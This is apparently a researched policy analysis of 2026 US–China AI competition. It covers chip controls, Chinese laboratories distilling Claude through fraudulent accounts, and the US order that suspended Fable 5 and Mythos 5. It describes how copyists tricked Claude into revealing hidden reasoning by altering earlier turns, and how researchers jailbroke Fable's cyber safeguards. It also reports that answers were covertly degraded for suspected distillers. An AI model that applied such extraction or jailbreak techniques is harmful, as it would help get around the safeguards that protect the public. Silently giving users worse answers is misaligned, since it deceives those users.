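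The chip rule came just as American AI companies were getting better at blocking Chinese laboratories from their models, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two as combined pressure on Chinese firms. Because they overlap, it will be hard to tell later which of them caused a given delay. Moonshot's competitor Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) is already behind schedule, partly for reasons unrelated to chips.

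### Chips leak too, but more slowly

Controls on physical goods have to be enforced, and smugglers have been getting advanced chips into China for years. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists a series of US prosecutions. In the largest, in March 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server company Super Micro and two associates of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China, using dummy servers to deceive auditors. A senior US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Nvidia chips barred from export to China, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

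The US government has also deliberately allowed some chips through. In January 2026 it began considering, case by case, licences for China to buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. The committee says more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI companies. US officials had estimated that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce at most about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If the H200 sales went ahead, a Chinese laboratory that lost its rented chips in Malaysia might replace some of them with chips it had bought legally.

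Still, controls on computing slow a laboratory down more than account bans do. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for a long time, and a smuggler has to get them all past customs and keep them running. A reseller needs only a working account and can replace a closed one the same day. Smuggling chips worth billions can also lead to prison, while the usual penalty for reselling Claude is losing the account.

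Controls on computing lose this advantage when the aim is to stop somebody from using a model. The students in Changsha needed accounts rather than chips, so rules about data centres in Malaysia would not have slowed them down. Of the four routes to a capability, these controls slow a laboratory's own development but not evasion. They can also delay the release of open weights, since Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to download. If its next model came out six months late, a criminal gang waiting for it would be delayed by six months too, unless another developer published something as good in the meantime.

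## Copying hosted models by distillation

A laboratory that is short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only the text that a hosted model sends to every customer. Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about laboratories that distil a competitor's model without permission. Most of the cases that became public in 2026 involve Chinese companies, which Anthropic's rules already barred from using Claude.

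### How the student learns

In the original distillation method, from 2015, a student model learned to match a teacher model's output probabilities. For a language model, these are the probabilities it gives every possible next token at each step. Hosted models don't reveal enough of them for this method to work. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, people now use "distillation" to mean training on text that a stronger model wrote.

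Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects several thousand real bugs, each with tests that show whether a repair works, and sends them to the teacher as prompts. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is available. Then it runs the tests and throws out the repairs that fail, as well as duplicates and refusals. It trains the student on the rest.

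In training, the student goes through each saved answer and tries to predict the next token. If x is the prompt and y1, y2, … yT are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)]

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a 50 per cent chance, and 0.11 if the student gave it 90 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights a little at a time to reduce the total loss over all the saved answers, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

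Laboratories want the teacher model's reasoning because a finished bug fix may be ten lines long and not show how the teacher found the bug. If the saved text includes that reasoning, with its false starts and checks, the student model learns to predict those steps too.

A teacher can also grade the student's own answers. It scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

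### What the copy gains and what it loses

The gains from distillation vary widely. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that if a laboratory has no good training method of its own for some skill, a fairly small amount of data from the leading model can produce a large improvement. A student model can even outperform its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once its best model, ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

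But adding a teacher's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict. The benefit is also limited because the best models now need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to practise on its own attempts because another model's can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, so a laboratory with excellent copied data still needs a lot of chips.

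The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. It can't learn safeguards that never appear in the original's answers, such as the filters that providers run alongside a model to screen requests. Refusals do appear, but a laboratory has good reason to discard them, since they don't teach the copy anything the laboratory wants it to learn. Anthropic's own experiments, described in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost every subject.

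Anthropic gives no scores for that finding, but it is plausible, and it means that a provider can't make copying safe just by refusing dangerous questions. The copying laboratory could add its own safeguards, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that these laboratories have released their models without adequate ones.

### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

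Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

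The numbers that Anthropic published in September were much larger:

| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
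| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and not every exchange became a training example. Z.AI, for instance, used many of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

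Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. This let Anthropic see what some of those customers were doing. One of them, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance data about a single person and thought the model was Kimi.

A laboratory can also obtain a model's outputs without having an account. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection. The provider sees only an ordinary customer's conversation, and the sale happens outside its service.

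#### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic did not publish the length of the answers. If each had 2,000 output tokens, and the price was $25 per million, the February campaigns would have cost:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $800,000

Interconnects assumes much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $4 million to $10 million. The real bill was probably lower, because resellers offer steep discounts and input tokens usually cost less than output tokens.

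Even $10 million is very little by industry standards. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American think tank, cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The teacher model's answers are cheap partly because another company has already paid to develop the model.

This is a substantial amount of training data. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used about 20 billion tokens of examples of this kind, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. By contrast, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, they total 300 million tokens and would have cost $7,500. His judgement was fair in February, but by July DeepSeek was making about 80 times as many exchanges in a fortnight.

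### How much distillation improves a model

The counts show how much data laboratories copied. It is much harder for outsiders to measure how much that data improved the laboratories' models, because they never see the same models trained without it.

Anthropic published its own controlled comparison in October 2026. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained a student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The student scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. It scored 71.8 per cent when trained on summaries of the reasoning instead.

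The student therefore scored 8.6 percentage points lower when trained only on summaries than when trained on Claude's real reasoning, a difference of about 43 of the 500 problems. This is good evidence that hiding the reasoning helps, but it doesn't measure how much distillation adds overall. That would require a third score, for the same student trained without any Claude data, because the student may already have been able to solve many of the problems. If it couldn't, the 71.8 per cent score would mean that a laboratory can gain a lot without ever seeing Claude's real reasoning.

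Anthropic also says its experiments found significant gains in coding, tool use and logical reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Without the scores, nobody else can tell how large those gains were.

#### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers have described the practice openly for years. In November 2026, Reuters reported on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies now develop software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

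The earliest project that Reuters describes dates from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. That warning still applies, although o1 and the Qwen model are long out of date.

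Later projects were more systematic. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored this material. In February 2026 researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems. These plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

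GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, so cutting off access to the newest model would not have affected the Meituan project. For many purposes, a laboratory doesn't need the newest teacher model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused. Once the American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team can train as many models as it likes on the answer.

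Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but AsiaOne reports that they contain no instructions to copy American models. Much of this distillation is meant to produce small, cheap models for factories. It matters commercially but has little to do with hacking or weapons.

### Hiding the reasoning and catching the copyists

Bans on Chinese users were in force throughout these campaigns, so the bans alone did not prevent distillation. Providers have therefore tried to make their answers less useful for training and to detect collection as it happens.

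Anthropic's main defence is to hide Claude's reasoning by encrypting it. Customers receive the encrypted text and send it back with their next request so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Copyists learned to trick Claude into printing the hidden text, often by changing an earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic responded with "preserved thinking", a check that rejects a request if the conversation no longer matches the one that produced the reasoning. The check covers every API account for the two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it covers only API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees most of the abuse.

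On some models, including those two, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for a laboratory to move its collection to new accounts after a ban.

This also burdens honest developers, who have had to change many programs that shorten or edit earlier parts of a long conversation. They can instead let the API drop the hidden reasoning, but Claude then often has to write considerably more, and they pay for the extra text.

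The other main defence is classifiers designed to detect attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, a company sending a million innocent requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, to make repeated attempts expensive. It also puts tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and has closed some accounts less than two hours after they started.

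Together these measures appear to have made a large difference. Anthropic said in October that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Anthropic calls this early evidence. It can count only the extraction it notices, so the true reduction is smaller if some laboratories have found a method it doesn't recognise. The starting point was also so high that a 90 per cent cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, almost as many as all three laboratories combined made in the campaigns disclosed in February.

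#### Moving to an easier target

Safeguards on one model can drive copiers to other models, including those of other companies. Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.AI employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. So Z.AI still got hacking data from American models.

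Competitors therefore need to cooperate, and some have started. By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to warn one another about attacks, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. IAPS wants the US standards agency, NIST, to develop minimum defences that smaller providers and cloud companies could also use.

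Providers have a financial incentive not to block distillers, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from them. If these were all output tokens priced at $25 per million, each trillion would have been worth $25 million. A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps their revenue and may also gain the customers Anthropic has rejected.

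#### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for altering and degrading Claude Fable 5's answers, without telling customers, when its system flagged possible distillation. Researchers and competitors objected that this could spoil evaluations of the model and legitimate development work. Anthropic agreed to send such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead and to show users when it did so, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026).

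Three months later, the US government recommended much the same thing Anthropic had apologised for. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI urged companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation.

Secretly giving copyists bad answers has a practical advantage over visibly blocking them, because they may train on those answers instead of switching accounts at once. But the agencies also say that Chinese laboratories check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so this may not work for long. Wrongly suspected customers are less likely to run such checks. A hospital programmer could get faulty code without any warning, and a safety researcher could publish results for a model that had been made worse on purpose. Anthropic's visible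 version looks like the better choice, even if it makes copying somewhat easier.

### Washington's response and Beijing's denial

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum on the issue, called NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026).

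Kratsios told departments to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that this policy statement imposed no sanctions. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also conceded that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models.

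The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

Supporters of sanctions argue that technical defences don't punish anyone, so a laboratory risks little by trying again. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes increasing the pressure in steps. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List. The president would then authorise sanctions on the individuals and resellers involved, and finally block all the laboratories' dealings with Americans. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals,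 for which the United States has few substitutes.

Z.AI's record suggests that the first step would achieve little by itself. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, and Anthropic says it was collecting Claude's reasoning on a large scale in June 2026. The listing wasn't meant to deter distillation, but it restricts what American companies may supply, and a laboratory that uses false accounts is already getting around such restrictions.

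The law is also unclear. Using stolen payment cards is a crime almost anywhere, but distillation itself is not illegal, and it is uncertain whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets. IAPS favours considering sanctions for trade-secret theft, but admits that treating distillation as such theft would be a new interpretation. American companies are in an awkward position because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the owners' permission.

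As of mid-October 2026, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was instead considering bans on government use of Chinese models. One clause in the Senate's defence bill would also cover models distilled from the banned ones. Such bans might reduce Chinese developers' sales, but they wouldn't stop a laboratory from copying Claude.

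#### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. US officials accused the company of distilling it from leading American models and threatened an investigation and possibly sanctions. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot had taken "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the spokesperson says that the United States has no evidence, that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. The spokesperson adds that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu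 in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

The ministry's point about timing is partly right. Fable 5 was still new in June, and a large model takes months to train, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only a late stage of K3's training. But developers generally use copied answers at a late stage, and MiniMax needed less than a day to redirect its collection to a new model. The timing makes it unlikely that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, but Fable 5's answers could still have improved it.

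The agencies don't publish the evidence behind their claim, and Anthropic's September report only partly supports it. The report describes a large Moonshot campaign between May and July, but the vast majority of the relayed requests in the ten-day sample it analyses went to Opus models rather than Fable.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. This is a reason not to treat every detail in the advisory as established, though it doesn't make the accusation against Moonshot false.

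### Main reason, or one factor among several

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's report names none of the three. Both sides have an interest in their answers, since the official's supports tougher controls and the other protects the reputation of Chinese engineers.

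Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI all publish their models' weights, so the more their progress depends on distillation, the longer blocking it would delay anyone waiting to download a model equivalent to the hosted one.

The scale of the campaigns supports the official's view. Alibaba's reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, and a company doesn't build a secret operation of that size for something it considers marginal. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. So at least one large developer thought that distillation saved time. ByteDance still develops competitive models, but it has access to so many chips abroad that it is a poor guide to what Moonshot could do without Claude.

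Lambert, on the other side, accepts that distillation helps but doesn't think it is crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve in the later stages of training. He also doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. He wrote this in February, before Anthropic disclosed the larger campaigns. His argument about reinforcement learning is still good, but it is weaker now that Z.AI has used Claude to write tasks and score training data, and Alibaba has used it to develop the environments in which its models train. Claude can therefore do much of the preparation for reinforcement learning, but the laboratory still has to supply the chips and run the training.

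#### What Z.AI's delay can prove

The best test would be to stop distillation and see what happens to the models. Anthropic's defences came close enough to that in the autumn of 2026 for people to look for effects. In late November, The Business Times reported that Z.AI had missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the missed date, but only one of them cited better safeguards against distillation, and only as part of the reason.

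An anonymous source can be reliable about a fact that others can check, such as a missed date, but much less reliable about causes. Somebody at or near Z.AI may know exactly which data the engineers lacked, but may also prefer to blame American companies for a delay that had other causes. One obvious possible cause is the model's size. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), four times as many as the model Z.AI was selling at the time, and training a model that much larger often takes longer than planned.

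Even if the account is entirely right, it describes a short delay. Before the new US chip rule, Z.AI still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late. The source expected the chip rule, not the safeguards, to push the release into 2027. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week and said it performed as well as models about the size of GLM-5.5.

A delay of this kind can't settle the dispute either. A car factory that runs out of windscreens has to stop production, although windscreens are a small part of a car. Z.AI may have built its training around Claude's reasoning and lost weeks when it lost access, whether that reasoning accounted for a tenth of the model's ability or half of it. Z.AI may also find a replacement by paying people to write examples, buying old transcripts or using a less protected model as the teacher.

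The public evidence therefore doesn't fully support the official's claim. Distillation has probably saved Chinese laboratories much money and some time, particularly in coding and tool use. The only reported delay from blocking it is about a month, and the only evidence for that figure is one person's statement.

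## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two strongest models, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Resellers had undermined Anthropic's own bans on users in China, but they could not sell access to models that Anthropic had switched off. The shutdown is therefore the closest thing so far to a cutoff that no user could evade, although it lasted less than three weeks.

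### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had put on a model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

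The most important of these are classifiers, which block requests and answers that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys programmers who want ordinary help, but it means that someone who tricks the classifiers a little will usually get only a harmless answer that the classifiers were set to block. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

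Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It expected people to find narrow ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

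### From Amazon's report to the return on 1 July

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any problems.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He wrote that the company must apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia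 or other countries of concern would get the models, but did not describe the technical problem.

The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for all customers, while its older models stayed available. It later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship, which suggests it was preparing for a longer ban with nationality checks.

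Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until the department lifted the whole order on 30 June.

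| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anthropic's general customers | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | Anthropic's general customers | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

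*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the figure of more than 100 organisations. The widely available model, which had the stronger safeguards, was the last to return. That makes sense if the government was worried about who could reach the underlying model through faulty safeguards, since it could vet a hundred organisations but not millions of customers.

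### How a letter can create a licence requirement

American export rules for dual-use goods mostly work through published lists of items, destinations and companies. BIS can also send a company a private letter, called an is-informed letter, requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public notice or chance to comment.

Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was far broader, applying to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and to organisations incorporated outside the United States.

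On the government's reading, a programmer who used Fable in Toronto would receive an export, and a German engineer who used it in Boston would receive a "deemed export", as if Anthropic had sent it to Germany. Lutnick also listed re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another), transfers within a foreign country, and "deemed re-exports", such as a release in Paris to a Brazilian employee. Together, these categories covered every possible foreign user.

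Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so more departments would have reviewed a company's application for a licence than reviewed the order.

#### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as one ground for the order. The section lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

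The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. Under the text published by BIS, the bureau may require a licence when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or the countries under the heaviest US sanctions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the law firm knows of no precedent for turning that risk into a licence requirement for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose.

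The government could answer that people would have evaded a narrower order. Because users can get access through resellers, a ban on only Chinese and Russian users would have added little to the ban Anthropic already had. This is a practical argument for a worldwide order, and the regulation does mention the risk of diversion. The argument is harder to apply to a German colleague in Anthropic's own office, whom the company can identify and supervise.

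### Why using a model had not counted as an export

Both grounds give the government power over exports, so they help it only if sending someone an answer to a prompt is an export. The department had for years taken the opposite view of similar services. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS consistently held that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no source code or controlled technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and the cloud industry had relied on them.

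The rule on deemed exports applies to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, design or code, so the essay calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat their access as a release.

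Commerce could reply that users can learn the technology from a model's answers through distillation. This is the government's best factual argument, given how much Chinese laboratories have collected from Claude. The legal difficulty is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the chance of distillation should not make giving access to a model one.

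Another theory treats the models' answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build or operate one might qualify. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the definition arguably covers such outputs. But it clearly doesn't cover a recipe or a translated letter, so the theory supports a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters can't block the dangerous answers. The theory also doesn't fit what Lutnick wrote, because he restricted the models by name and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make.

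Weights are much easier to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees who work with them directly. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for restricting researchers whom Anthropic might need to repair the safeguards than for restricting the foreign customers it was mainly about.

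#### The weights rule that the government had dropped

The United States briefly had a control on model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule put the weights of some models on the control list and set new limits on chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Even if the rule had survived, it would not have settled the Fable case, because it did not cover people who use a model without receiving its weights. But it was public and applied to every developer, whereas the Trump administration's June 2026 order was a private letter that restricted two models from one company.

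Anthropic might have had its own defence, because the regulations exempt published software. According to the Harvard essay, Fable plausibly qualified for the exemption because it was widely distributed. The claim seems weak, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable without publishing the software. It would also be hard to reconcile with the company's better argument that customers never receive the model.

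### What Congress and the courts have left open

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who access controlled American items over a network. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power BIS already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

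The Senate received the bill on 13 January and sent it to the Banking Committee, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. A companion bill by Senator David McCormick had been in the same committee since December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills were still in committee in June, when Lutnick acted as if he already had the power they would grant.

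Part of the idea may now become law by another route. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the package includes language supported by McCormick against Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Congress usually passes the defence bill, so BIS could soon have clear authority over the remote use of chips. The reported language does not mention the remote use of models, so it would not settle the question raised by the Fable order.

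A court might have answered this question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington. It had built its product around Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians who work in Canada. The company said the shutdown was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

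Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block while the case went on. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate law on economic sanctions. Anthropic took no part in the suit and did not file its own.

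Legion dropped the case after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers. No judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Daniel Bernstein's case against the encryption controls had ended much the same way. The government can therefore send another such letter, and the company that receives it will have no ruling to rely on.

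### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. He said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

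If that is accurate, the government had a strong reason to act quickly. Anthropic described the model behind Fable as the best in the world at exploiting software, and only the safeguards kept the public from using it that way. In such a case, a regulator that waits for proof of harm may not get it until an attack has happened.

Some evidence supports the claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take the model off the market voluntarily. The claim that the company refused to repair the flaw is more doubtful. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted it on the Friday the letter arrived. If so, Anthropic had only hours to respond, and it says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

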